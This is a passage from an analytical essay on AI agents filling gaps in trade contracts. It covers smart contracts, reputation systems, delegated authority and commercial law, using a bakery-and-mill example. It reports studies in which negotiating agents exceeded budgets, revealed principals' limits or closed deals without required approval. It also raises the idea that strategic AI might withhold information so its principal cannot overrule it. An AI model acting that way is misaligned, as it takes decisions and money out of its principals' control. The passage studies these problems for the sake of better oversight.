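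One reply is that the parties can write a right to renegotiate into the contract. Sklaroff objects that this only moves the cost to the drafting stage. AI agents weaken that objection because they draft so cheaply, but somebody still has to think of the option.

Sklaroff also values the freedom not to enforce a term. Suppose the lorry arrives an hour after the deadline and the bakery does not mind. Under ERC-8183, the bakery cannot extend the deadline, and anyone could trigger the refund. The bakery could still pay the mill directly, but the mill would again have to trust it to do so.

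Sklaroff's third objection, from 2017, concerns vague terms such as "commercial reasonableness". Every computer on a blockchain has to get the same result from the same input, which rules out terms that call for judgment. ERC-8183 avoids this by letting the evaluator work outside the blockchain and report only its decision. Developers on the *ERC-8183* forum describe two evaluators that already work this way on a test network. A contract can therefore use vague terms and still pay out automatically. The objection no longer holds against programs of this kind, but these programs no longer have the independence from human judgment that attracted early supporters to smart contracts.

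### Can a court still step in?

Werbach and Cornell argue that courts cannot stop a smart contract from running or reverse what it has done. Exceptions, including a right to arbitration, have to be in the code from the start. Raskin, quoted in CryptoCoinsNews, distinguishes "strong" smart contracts, which are prohibitively expensive to alter, from "weak" ones, which a court can change fairly easily.

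Even a strong escrow leaves some disputes for a court to settle. *The Agent Economy* assumes that nobody can sue an agent, but if a bakery's agent buys from a mill's agent, the bakery can sue the mill. A judge who cannot reverse the payment can order the mill to pay the money back. This works less well when the counterparty is anonymous or abroad. Not all defenders of smart contracts want to replace the courts. Raskin, in *The Law and Legality of Smart Contracts*, sees benefits in lower transaction costs that leave the existing legal order in place.

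The court would have to decide what the firms had agreed to. Klass notes that two businesses may sign a legal contract about how they will use a smart contract, or may create a legal contract just by using one, and that scholars disagree about whether code is comparable to a written contract. This matters even for ERC-8183, whose text requires a payment into escrow to fail if the price has changed from the one the buyer expected. The sample code that Crapis and colleagues publish with it leaves out this check. If the mill's agent raised the price from 4,000 to 4,200 euros at the last moment, the sample code would take the higher amount, provided that the bakery's agent had authorised the program to withdraw that much. The mill could then cite the code to defend the higher price, and the bakery could cite the text to dispute it.

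## Can reputation and repeated dealing fill the gaps?

The bakery and the mill trade every week, so each has something to lose if it takes advantage of the other during the port closure. In *Non-Contractual Relations in Business*, Macaulay (1963) interviewed businessmen and lawyers in Wisconsin and reported that firms often left important matters unplanned. When something went wrong, the businessmen usually telephoned each other and worked it out without mentioning the contract, because they wanted to keep doing business together.

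Economists use the term "relational contract" for an informal agreement that the parties keep because they value their future dealings, though no court would enforce it. According to *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 2001), such a contract can depend on facts that both firms can see but could not prove to a court, and on events that would have cost too much to describe beforehand. Even a 1,700-page agreement between General Motors and the car workers' union had important gaps that informal agreements covered.

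### When does the mill keep the understanding?

Suppose the two firms have an unwritten understanding that they will split the gain equally when something unexpected happens, and that the mill may legally walk away. In the week of the closure, an equal split means a price of 400 euros a tonne for the substitute. But the bakery would pay up to 440, so the mill could demand that price and gain an extra 40 × 10 = 400 euros. If the bakery then stopped buying from it, the mill would lose 500 euros in every later week.

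Let G be the one-time gain and L the weekly loss. Let δ be the weekly discount factor, which is what a euro from next week's trade is worth today, allowing for interest and for the chance that the trade ends anyway. The future losses are worth L × (δ + δ² + δ³ + …) today, or L × δ/(1 − δ). The mill keeps the understanding if

G ≤ L × δ/(1 − δ), or equivalently δ ≥ G/(G + L).

For the mill, the threshold is 400/(400 + 500), or about 0.44. Interest over a week is tiny, so δ is mostly the chance that the firms will still be trading next week. Even a mill that puts this chance at 50% would do better not to demand 440 euros.

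The bakery has to pass the same test, and the law affects which firm is tempted. If the law lets the bakery insist on the promised flour, the mill cannot demand 440 euros, but the bakery can use its right to push the price down to 315. That would gain it 850 euros once and put 1,000 euros a week at risk, so its threshold is 850/1,850, or about 0.46. Baker and colleagues prove more generally that the ownership of an asset changes each side's temptation to break an unwritten understanding. They credit the economist Benjamin Klein with observing that a firm can break such an understanding by enforcing the written contract. So the formal contract still matters, and in a later essay Gibbons, Baker and Murphy describe their work on how it might help firms adapt informally as events unfold.

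The threshold also depends on what the firms could earn elsewhere after a quarrel. If the mill could earn 400 euros a week selling to someone else, losing the bakery would cost it only 100 euros a week, and the threshold would rise to 400/500 = 0.8. If it could earn the full 500, no discount factor below 1 would be high enough. Baker and colleagues similarly find that even a mediocre market in one-off deals can make a better long-term arrangement impossible. This is a worry with AI agents because they make it easier to find new partners.

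The bakery must also be willing to carry out its threat to leave. It gains 1,000 euros a week from the mill's flour, so leaving is expensive unless another mill can supply it. If the bakery's agent gave in as readily as the AI sellers in the one-off games of Yao and colleagues, the bakery would return the following week, and its threat would do little to deter the mill.

Private information limits these understandings too. Levin (2003), in *Relational Incentive Contracts*, showed that the best self-enforcing arrangement can often use the same simple terms in every period, but may have to ignore changes in a cost that only one side can see. For example, if the bakery cannot tell a mild closure from a severe one, the firms might do best to settle on the substitute in every closure, although this wastes 100 euros in a mild one.

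### Why names matter

The calculation so far assumes that the bakery knows who exploited it. If p is the chance that its trading partners recognise and punish the mill, the condition becomes

δ ≥ G/(G + pL).

If the chance of recognition is only one in ten, the threshold is 400/(400 + 50), or about 0.89. The mill would have to expect about eight more weeks of trade for good behaviour to be profitable, compared with less than one week if recognition were certain.

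AI agents are harder to recognize because an owner can quickly copy one, rename it or move it to another model. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) warns that people could use swarms of cloned or model-swapped agents to avoid reputation systems.

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models internet users who can change their names for free. Players meet at random, and each earns 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. A player who cheats a cooperative partner earns 2, and the partner loses 1. If names are permanent and everyone can see past behaviour, players can sustain full cooperation by punishing anyone who cheated in the previous round, as long as no more than half of the players leave after each round. If names are free, a player can cheat, take a new name and earn 2 again.

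Players could threaten to stop cooperating forever if anyone cheats. That threat works in theory, but a single malicious player or mistyped command would end all cooperation. Friedman and Resnick prove that once a small share of players are malicious or make mistakes, no arrangement does much better than distrusting all newcomers, who have to accept bad treatment for a while.

In the flour market, a renamed mill could gain 400 euros from the closure, so the dues would have to cost it at least that much. A discount of 10 euros a tonne during its first four weeks would be enough, but every honest new mill would have to offer it too.

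An entry fee could replace the dues, though it would keep out some small traders. Friedman and Resnick prefer a certificate that gives each person one permanent name in each market without revealing who they are. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes a somewhat similar system in China that checks a person's identity once and links all of that person's agents to it. The paper also defends the privacy of small firms that do not want to reveal their legal identity to every counterparty.

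Another remedy is a deposit. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) models a trader that can build a valuable reputation and then abandon its identity after misconduct, and shows how financial penalties can change its incentives. If δ is 0.8 and the chance of recognition is one in ten, the future trade at risk is worth only 0.1 × 500 × 4 = 200 euros to the mill. A deposit of 200 euros would make up the difference if the mill were sure to lose it for demanding 440. But the contract doesn't specify whether that demand is misconduct, so someone would have to decide.

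### Whose reputation is it?

*AI Identity* (2026) distinguishes several things people tend to call "the agent". A model is the trained system. An agent is a model with particular instructions and tools, and thousands of copies may run at once. Any of these may also have permission to act for someone else. A reputation could attach to the agent, the model, or the people behind them.

| Holder of the reputation | What a good record suggests | Main weakness |
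|---|---|---|
| Agent | This setup has behaved well | The owner can change its instructions or start a new one |
| Model | It is competent at this kind of deal | Owners instruct it differently, and new versions replace it |
| Developer | Its models are generally reliable | One mill's conduct hardly affects it |
| Principal | This firm keeps its understandings | The owner can hide behind a new company |

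For the incentive to work, the reputation should attach to the principal, because the principal writes the instructions and loses the future trade. In ContractSim, changing the instructions alone made frequent breaches rare, so the bakery would learn little about a particular mill from a model's general record. Records other than the principal's are still useful for judging competence, because a mill with an excellent history may switch to a model that misreads contracts, and the owner's reputation would not reveal this.

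*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that agents carry traceable identifiers and credentials that they cannot transfer, and that developers signal material changes to a model so that its credentials are checked again. Copies of an agent would still be a problem. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) points out that two copies can hold identical memories and give the same answers about who they are, so a system needs a record of which one has authority to continue. If both copies of the mill's agent made promises to the bakery, the simplest solution would be to hold the mill responsible for both.

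### What cotton merchants have

A relational contract also needs a shared idea of what counts as cheating. The bakery may consider 440 euros extortionate, while the mill considers it the going rate in a shortage. Merchant communities can settle such questions with trade rules and custom.

In *Private Commercial Law in the Cotton Industry* (2001), Bernstein reports that the American cotton industry has almost entirely opted out of the public legal system. Its private system dates from the mid-1800s, and most traders know the rules. Its tribunals decide disputes quickly and cheaply and give written reasons, and the losers usually comply promptly. Bernstein's earlier study of grain and feed traders, *Merchant Law in a Merchant Court* (1996), found that traders were flexible while they hoped to keep dealing with each other, but wanted arbitrators to apply the written terms once a relationship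 had broken down.

"Custom" here covers both the informal adjustments that a mill and a bakery make because they will meet again and the trade's own rulebook, which applies when they can no longer agree. A flour association could adopt a rule that a mill may send the next grade down during a port closure at a discount of 60 euros a tonne. The rule would apply even if neither firm had thought about port closures, and both would know that a demand for 440 euros broke it.

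Even in this system, motives are hard to judge. Bernstein notes that a quality inspector can establish that a shipment did not conform to the contract, but not whether the seller deliberately sent nonconforming goods. Merchants who have known each other for years can use that experience to decide whether to forgive a bad shipment. An AI agent that meets a new counterparty overnight has little experience of that counterparty to use.

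Most agent markets do not yet have a common rulebook, a trusted tribunal or a membership that traders would hate to lose, though this depends on the type of market. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes shared environments, in which several organisations accept common rules, from open ones with no central authority. A shared environment could admit only identified firms, publish trade rules and exclude firms that ignored its rulings. It would then resemble the cotton trade, including in keeping disputes out of public courts. An open registry that anyone can join for a few cents could not exclude anyone for long.

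### Do AI agents respond to reputation?

In ContractSim, agents broke fewer contracts when warned about losing future ones, and Sajja and Zimmermann conclude that an economy of AI agents will need real institutional incentives to keep them honest. Two other experiments test whether reputation can provide such incentives.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models on four games in which each player can gain by cheating but everyone does better if all cooperate. The models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both since overtaken by newer models. Each was told to maximise its own points. In the repeated versions, each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, and players could see the results of the last three rounds. In the table, 0% is the payoff when everyone cheats and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

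| Arrangement | Share of the gain from cooperation |
|---|---|
| Single game, nothing added | 7% |
| New partner each round, with the partner's record and the records of its past partners | 23% |
| New partner each round, with the partner's own record only | 32% |
| Same partner each round | 59% |
| Mediator that can play for those who delegate to it | 70% |
| Binding contract on payments | 80% |

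Reputation did worst of the added arrangements, although in theory all of them can support full cooperation. Extra information about past partners made reputation less effective. The models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history. In further tests with the prisoner's dilemma, reputation worked better when another round was less likely, the opposite of what the condition for the mill predicts.

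The contracts that reached 80% could set a payment for every possible action, so they did not need to have any gaps. Their result therefore does not show that contracts would do better than reputation in the port closure. The better comparison for the flour case is between dealing repeatedly with the same partner and dealing with strangers who have a record, and repeated dealing did much better. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which the more successful models gradually replaced the others, the share under repeated dealing rose from 59% to 99%.

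*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results from gossip. In its main game, one agent can give up an amount c so that another gains a larger amount b, and no pair meets twice. The recipient then posts a public message about the donor, in one of five tones from praise to harsh criticism. Cooperation can last if the discount factor is at least c/b, so giving up 1 to provide 5 would need a factor of only 0.2.

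Without gossip, six of the eight models never gave anything, and the other two gave 8% and 36% of the time. With gossip, all eight gave between 60% and 100% of the time. Cooperation generally rose with the discount factor, as the theory predicts, especially among models trained to reason at length. Most of those models stopped cooperating when the game had a known last round, with or without gossip. A flour contract with a fixed end and no prospect of renewal might have the same problem.

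These agents were fairly good at handling lies. Zhu and colleagues added two attackers that always cheated, praised each other and spread false complaints about everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the attackers, partly because they compared the gossip with their own experience.

The two experiments differ in too many ways to say exactly why gossip did so much better than a record of past moves. One plausible reason is that the sender of a message can say whether an action seemed fair, while agents who see only a record have to work that out themselves. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a 1 or a 0 and did not tell the agents what the numbers meant, cooperation fell sharply. Even when the agents knew the meaning, several models did worse than with written messages. These results are discouraging for systems that reduce reputation to a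 score.

### What the public registries contain

ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for public registries of AI agents on blockchains. One registry gives each agent an identity, another stores clients' ratings of the agent, and a third is meant to hold independent checks of the agent's work. The identity and ratings registries opened on Ethereum in January 2026. Xiong and colleagues collected all records from these two registries on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base up to 13 May 2026 and found no working version of the third.

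| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a listed service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Ratings with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

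Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose accounts had received their first funds from the same source, either directly or through a chain of other accounts. This evidence is indirect, since unrelated people can share a source of funds. But the largest groups also moved from agent to agent, giving the same scores with the same labels, which looks more like automation than independent customers.

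Faking a rating costs almost nothing. A mill with 20 ratings averaging 80 out of 100 could raise its average to 90 with 20 fake perfect scores. At the median cost on Base of $0.0027 a rating, those would cost about 5 cents. The registry does not cap scores at 100, so a single rating of 290 would also work. A rival could ruin the mill's average with one very negative rating.

The scores are also hard to compare. Reviewers use the same label for marks out of 5 and out of 100, and some enter an agent's revenue in dollars as its score. Xiong and colleagues recommend fixed scales, medians rather than averages, proof of a real transaction, and a cost for reviewers that rises with their influence. *AgentValve* (2026) instead has agents limit how much trust they extend to others, so a cheat who invents more identities cannot raise the total trust that honest agents have extended to the cheat's part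 of the network.

Agents on ERC-8004 can also change owners, because each identity is a transferable token. A buyer could therefore acquire a good reputation and then exploit it. However, being able to sell a reputation can also encourage honesty. A mill about to close has no future trade to protect, but it still has a reason to deal honestly until the end if it can sell its good name for more than it would gain by cheating. Friedman and Resnick cite work by the economist Steven Tadelis that makes this argument.

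### A pleased partner and a badly served owner

Better registries would still lack information needed for some purposes. ERC-8004 forbids an agent's owner from rating it, which is a sensible rule against self-promotion, but it means the record shows what counterparties thought of the agent and not whether it served its principal.

Suppose the mill's agent sells the substitute for 360 euros a tonne during the closure. The bakery gains 800 euros and the mill gains nothing. The bakery's agent has good reason to give the mill's agent a perfect score, and other bakeries will be keen to deal with the mill. An agent that drives a hard but fair bargain at 400 euros may score lower. If owners choose agents by their ratings, or if agents try to raise their own ratings, agents will tend to fill gaps in the counterparty's favour.

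The record may also leave out the bakery owner's experience. If the bakery's agent posts the rating when the lorry arrives, the score reflects what the agent checked, but the owner may discover the next morning that the dough does not rise. People also hesitate to complain. Friedman and Resnick mention that eBay's founder had to urge users to leave negative feedback, apparently because users feared receiving it in return.

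Ratings are least informative about the events that cause gaps. If a port closes for one week in 20 years, the mill can collect more than 1,000 good ratings for ordinary deliveries before anyone learns how it behaves in a closure. Those ratings would show that it delivers on time and sends the right grade. The bakery could better predict the mill's behavior in a closure from a description of how it treated another customer during a strike or a drought.

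## How does gap-filling by agents take decisions away from the people they act for?

The bakery's owner told an agent to buy 10 tonnes of bread flour a week for at most 420 euros a tonne. When the port closes, the owner still has the right to refuse the substitute, rewrite the mandate or switch the agent off. But if the agent accepts the substitute within seconds and the owner never hears about it, those rights have no effect on what the bakery gets.

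### Why people fill gaps in instructions more easily

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that instructions are always incomplete, even for human employees, and use a borrowed example to explain why this usually causes less trouble with people. A robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room, and someone later puts a vase in its path. If the robot is rewarded only for moving boxes, it knocks the vase over. A person paid by the box walks around the vase because they know that if they broke it, they could be charged for it, lose their job or feel guilty. No simple rule about vases would replace this knowledge, because breaking the vase may be the right thing to do if the boxes contain equipment that trauma patients urgently need.

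A current language model can reliably predict that people dislike broken vases, but it is less likely to predict what a particular owner cares about, such as whether the bakery's oldest customers would notice a lower grade of flour. Employees learn a manager's plans and values through training and everyday work, and the manager can check their understanding in conversation. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), a philosophical paper, argues that for an AI agent, people have to state these plans and values explicitly beforehand, in a form they can inspect later.

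This seems a little too strong, since an agent can also ask questions and read years of the bakery's emails. But the paper is right that much of what a long-serving buyer knows was never written down, and asking the owner to write it all down brings back the original problem.

### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. For example, shareholders have formal authority over a company's directors, but the directors may follow the top managers, who often approve whatever their divisions propose.

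The difference comes from who has information. In the model, a principal and an agent each try to find out which of several projects is best. The principal succeeds with probability E and the agent with probability e. If the principal has formal authority and knows the options, the principal chooses. If only the agent knows them, the agent recommends its own favourite and the principal approves it, because choosing without information could be much worse. If neither knows them, no project goes ahead.

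Let B be the principal's gain from the best project, and let α be the share of B that the principal can expect from the agent's favourite. Leaving aside the cost of finding out, the principal expects

E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B.

If the agent has formal authority instead, the agent chooses whenever it is informed, and the principal expects

e × α × B + (1 − e) × E × B.

Suppose the best response to a gap is worth 100 euros to the bakery's owner. The owner has a 10% chance of knowing enough to choose it, and the agent has a 90% chance. With α at 0.8, an informed agent's choice is worth 80 euros to the owner on average. The owner therefore expects 10 + 64.8 = 74.8 euros with formal authority and 72 + 1 = 73 euros without it. Formal authority is worth only 1.80 euros because it matters only when both are informed and they disagree. In 81% of cases, only the agent is informed, so it effectively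 decides even though the owner could overrule it.

Aghion and Tirole show that a principal loses real authority when there are too many decisions to look into or when decisions are urgent. An owner who has an hour a day and needs three minutes to understand each gap can look into 20 gaps a day. If agents run into 2,000 gaps a day, that is 1% of them. When agents settle a gap within seconds, the owner has no time to look into it first.

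### When giving up control helps

In the model, an agent that expects the principal to overrule it has less reason to prepare. Suppose a human buyer's boss is well informed half the time, so the buyer prepares properly only 40% of the time. With α still at 0.8, the boss expects 50 + 16 = 66 euros. If giving the buyer the right to decide makes the buyer prepare properly 90% of the time, and the boss stays as well informed as before, the boss expects 72 + 5 = 77 euros, a gain of 11 euros despite losing control.

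Aghion and Tirole also expect principals to delegate decisions that matter little to them or on which they trust the agent. This reasoning applies well to AI agents, but the argument about motivation mostly does not. Ordinary software keeps comparing flour prices after the bakery's owner rejects a suggestion. The owner can therefore keep a veto without reducing the agent's effort, and using it mainly takes the owner's time.

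Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think the original argument could apply to more strategic AI systems, which might withhold information if they expected the human to use it to overrule them. *Intelligent AI Delegation* says that most present-day agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but expects this to change once agents act for many different people and organisations. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market, people lose out because their agents make mistakes, not because the agents have interests of their own. For now, then, α is below 1 mainly because agents misunderstand what their principals want.

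### How small choices add up

Suppose it costs 15 euros of time and delay to ask the principal about a gap. If the agent doesn't ask, its choice is worth 6 euros less on average than the one the principal would have made. The agent is right not to ask, since this saves 9 euros. But if copies of the agent fill 10,000 gaps a day, their choices cost the principals 60,000 euros a day. (These figures are invented to illustrate the point.)

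Asking about every gap would have cost 150,000 euros, so the total does not show that the agents should have done so. But one question that covers many gaps can be worth asking even when a question about a single gap is not. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 gaps belong to one large firm and concern whether it will accept a lower grade. One general answer would cost 15 euros and could save as much as 12,000 euros a day. An agent that compares the 15-euro cost with the 6 euros it could save at each gap would never ask for that answer.

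If the gaps are spread across 10,000 small firms instead, each loses 6 euros a day, and none has much reason to investigate. They may not know that other firms have the same problem.

The risk also depends on whether the errors are independent. Suppose the average loss of 6 euros comes from a 10% chance of losing 60. If the 10,000 errors are independent, about 1,000 choices go wrong, and the daily loss is nearly always between 56,000 and 64,000 euros. If every copy misreads the same phrase in the same way, the firm might lose nothing on nine days out of ten and 600,000 euros on the other. The average is the same, but a firm can budget for the first pattern much more easily. Worse, if the shared error is a lasting bias towards one reading, it recurs every day until somebody notices.

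Some shared tendencies come from the company that trained the model. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, calls this "stacked delegation", because a firm hands its judgement to a system whose limits an outside vendor has set. Park treats those limits as a budget κ for how far prompts and context can move a model from its usual recommendation. If the model normally favours one of two options with probability p, getting it to favour the other requires a budget of at least

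½ × ln(0.5/p) + ½ × ln(0.5/(1 − p)).

This is about 0.51 when p is 90% and 1.61 when p is 99%, so a strong default is much harder to reverse.

Park tested this with 20 business scenarios in which a model had to choose between two actions. After alignment training, which adjusts a model towards its developer's values, a version of Meta's Llama was much less able to change its recommendation than before, even when the context gave a legitimate reason. Commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic were about as rigid or more so. The scenarios involved matters such as physical safety and honesty, on which developers may want their models to be rigid. The results don't show that a model would be equally rigid about flour, where a plain instruction from the owner may be enough to change its choice.

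### How repeated conduct changes the contract

What the agents do can also affect the contract itself. Section 1-303 of the Uniform Commercial Code gives legal weight to a "course of performance". Under New York's version, reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Course of Performance, Course of Dealing, and Usage of Trade* (2014), a course of performance exists when one party has repeated occasions to perform and the other, knowing what the performance is and having a chance to object, accepts it or does not object. A court can use such conduct to interpret, supplement or qualify the contract's terms.

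Suppose rail delays disrupt the mill's supplies in five separate weeks. Each time, the mill sends the substitute at 400 euros a tonne and the bakery's agent automatically accepts it. When the port closes, the mill sends the substitute again, and this time the owner objects. The mill can argue that both firms have treated the substitute as "flour" during disruptions. The agent may therefore have settled what counts as flour during disruptions for the rest of the contract, even though the owner never decided it.

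A clear written term would help the owner, because express terms prevail over conduct when a court cannot reasonably reconcile the two. But conduct inconsistent with a term can be evidence that a party waived it or agreed to change it, subject to the Code's separate rule on modification.

The effect can spread beyond one contract. If the firms sign a new agreement next year, their past conduct may count as a "course of dealing" and help a court interpret the new agreement. If enough mills and bakeries behave in the same way, the practice may become a "usage of trade", which can affect firms that should have known about it, even if their own agents never accepted a substitute. Letting something pass is enough to move this process forward, and somebody has to object to stop it. It can hurt the mill too, for example if its agent keeps accepting late payments.

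### Does the agent's acceptance count as the owner's?

Courts would probably attribute the agent's acceptance to the bakery, for the same reasons that make the contract binding. The knowledge requirement is harder to satisfy. If the agent is only a tool, a delivery record in its files may not count as something the owner knew.

Section 1-202 of the Code defines knowledge as actual knowledge. An organisation's knowledge counts from when the information reached the individual conducting the transaction, or would have reached that person if the organisation had been duly diligent. Perhaps no individual conducted the flour deal, but a court could decide that a diligent bakery reads its delivery reports, and the bakery's staff opened the sacks. The court would therefore have good grounds to count the five acceptances. It would have weaker grounds if the contract were for data that one program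 sent and another used without anyone seeing it.

The mill also has a fair argument. It saw the bakery accept the substitute five times and may have planned its purchases around that. If the owner could always answer that no one at the bakery knew about the substitutions, the mill could never rely on anything the bakery's agent did.

### What people noticed in Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is a rare experiment in which agents traded goods that people really owned. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees for less than 10 minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each person's agent then had 100 dollars to spend and traded with the others on Slack, an office messaging service. The agents could not consult anyone once trading began, and nobody had to approve a deal. The agents made 186 deals worth just over 4,000 dollars in total, and the employees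 then carried them out.

Anthropic ran four versions of the market, three of which did not count. In two versions, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Both models are now old, but the experiment shows what happened when some people unknowingly had weaker representation.

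| Measure | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Statistically significant at 5%? |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | Yes |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | Yes |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | Yes |
| Chance that an offered item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | No |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | No |

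The median price was 12 dollars, so these differences were large in relative terms. People rated the fairness of the deals at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku, on a scale where 4 is perfectly balanced. Anthropic also asked people to rank their overall results in the four versions. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku.

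Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model did not notice their disadvantage. The fairness ratings support this, but the ranking supports it less clearly. With 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate preference. A difference of 2 or 3 dollars may also matter less to people than which items they got.

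One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. He had presumably never thought to say he didn't want a second one. Anthropic points out that the agent had guessed his taste remarkably well from a short interview. An agent can know what someone likes but still not know other facts, such as what they already own, that decide whether they want to buy it.

### Do better instructions give people more control?

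Some employees in Project Deal told their agents to bargain aggressively, while others asked them to be nice to colleagues. The aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold or on what buyers paid. Sellers who gave those instructions got about 6 dollars more for their items, but almost all of this was because they had asked for higher prices in their interviews. So the prices people gave their agents had more effect than the bargaining style they asked for.

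Imas, Lee and Misra reached a different conclusion in *Agentic Interactions*, where people wrote instructions for agents that bargained for them as buyers or sellers. Some people were much better than others at getting an agent to pursue what they wanted, a skill they call "machine fluency". The principals' gender and personality helped predict the results, even though the agents knew neither. In the summary of a talk about the work, Imas reports that outcomes varied at least as much as when people negotiated for themselves.

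The two studies are compatible if tone matters little but other parts of an instruction matter a lot. Project Deal also used an interviewer to collect everyone's wishes, which may have helped people who would have written poor instructions on their own. If so, how much skill people need to keep control of an agent depends partly on how a product collects their instructions.

### Did buying agents really exceed their budgets?

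According to an article by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, agents bought phones for much more than the user's budget 10% of the time, and close to 20% of the time when the budget was mid-range. The article also says that agents routinely disclosed private budgets despite instructions not to. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes an agent with a $500 budget that agreed to pay $900 for an iPhone.

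The figures match those in *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), in which nine language models bargained over electronics, vehicles and houses. Buyers' budgets ranged from 20% below the wholesale price to 20% above the retail price. The 10% figure applies only to weak models. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model even then, exceeded its budget in 11.8% of cases, while GPT-4o-mini did so in 0.4%. The simple average for the nine models was 3.7%. *Is agentic AI good at the art of the deal*, another Gilbert + Tobin article, also attributes the higher figures to weaker models, and gives Qwen2.5-7B's rate with a mid-range budget as 18.7%. No model exceeded a budget at or above the retail price. All nine models are far behind current ones.

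Exceeding a budget also breaks a clear instruction, so it isn't an example of filling a gap. The claim about disclosure is more relevant, because the experiment told buyer agents "Don't reveal your budget unless necessary" without defining "necessary". Many agents told the seller their budget as soon as it asked. Doing so was usually a poor choice, but the instruction left that choice to the agents.

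The agents also made expensive choices that stayed within their budgets. Some paid more than the retail price, typically after the seller had learned how much they could spend. Agents with larger budgets bargained less, and the average discount was almost 9 percentage points smaller with the largest budgets than with the smallest. If the bakery's agent treated its limit of 420 euros a tonne as a good price and stopped bargaining there, it would stay within its mandate, but the owner would pay 200 euros a week more than at 400 euros.

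### A newer test of whether agents ask

*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) introduces SovereignNegotiation-Bench, which measures more directly whether agents leave decisions to their principals. Each principal sets two thresholds. The agent can accept an offer above the higher one on its own, and it must never accept an offer below the lower one. For offers in between, it has to ask the principal, which uses only one of its ten turns. It also needs the principal's approval to share some documents. In 30% of situations, the principal tightens the lower threshold during the negotiation.

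Liu tested 17 models with public weights. Depending on the model, agents made a deal or shared a protected document without the required approval in 2% to 23% of episodes, and revealed the principal's limit in 2% to 80%. Across all models, 48% of agreements involved at least one breach of duty. Models that closed more deals tended to do better overall, but closing a deal did not mean the agent had followed its instructions.

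A careful rule-based program got the right result without a serious breach in 92% of scenarios, compared with 6% to 75% for the language models. Liu wrote that program knowing how the test worked, so its score shows what is possible rather than what an ordinary developer would achieve. When the same program added one sentence revealing the principal's limit, its average share of the available gain fell from 70% to zero. The other side was a program designed to exploit any such disclosure, whereas current AI agents often fail to exploit one.

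These results are more recent than those of Zhu, Sun and colleagues, but they may not apply to the strongest commercial models. Liu ran the models with reasoning off or set low. Better prompts and a check in the surrounding code were tested on only one model, and neither made much difference.

### The case for letting agents decide

People delegated decisions long before software agents existed. The bakery's owner could hire a buyer who accepted substitutes without asking, and few people would call that a loss of control. Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, accept that delegation is everywhere, but point out that legal duties and accountability let people trust a lawyer or an estate agent without watching them closely. A buyer who ignored the owner's wishes could lose their job or reputation. Kolt similarly observes that agency law and the economic theory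 of agents developed around human beings. These points weaken the comparison between an AI agent and a human buyer, but they don't show that the AI agent's decisions are worse.

Principals can also set limits, which work best for prices, quantities and dates, and less well for what makes a purchase worthwhile. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, imagines an agent booking a family holiday on a budget of 5,000 dollars. It books flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, although it had authority for every payment and every seller delivered what the agent ordered. Wagman also warns that an agent's platform may begin to earn money from sellers, which would give the platform a reason to favour them that is hidden from the user.

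The most persuasive argument for delegation is that the owner may not decide any better than the agent. Someone answering the 200th question of the day may approve anything just to finish. If a tired owner's answers lost 8 euros on average and the agent's lost 6, asking the owner would make things worse even if it were free. *Intelligent AI Delegation* treats how many agents a person can supervise without excessive fatigue as an open question. None of the experiments described here compared an agent's choices with a tired owner's, so the argument is plausible but untested.

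The case for delegating routine gaps seems convincing to us. When an owner lets an agent choose lorries and delivery times, the attention saved is worth more to the owner than making those choices. The case is much weaker when the agent cannot tell a routine gap from one the owner would want to settle personally, as with the lower grade of flour.

### What would show a real transfer of discretion?

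Aghion and Tirole suggest measuring real authority by counting how often a principal overrules an agent, looking at whom the decisions benefit, or finding out whom outsiders try to win over. The count is hard to interpret with human agents because they may not propose things they expect the principal to reject.

A high approval rate is also hard to interpret with AI agents. In November 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its agents pay merchants but requires a person to approve each purchase. If users approved 99% of purchases, this could mean that the agents understood them very well or that the users had stopped reading the requests. If users instead approved only the original instruction, as Wagman expects and thinks they should, there would be no refusals of individual purchases to count.

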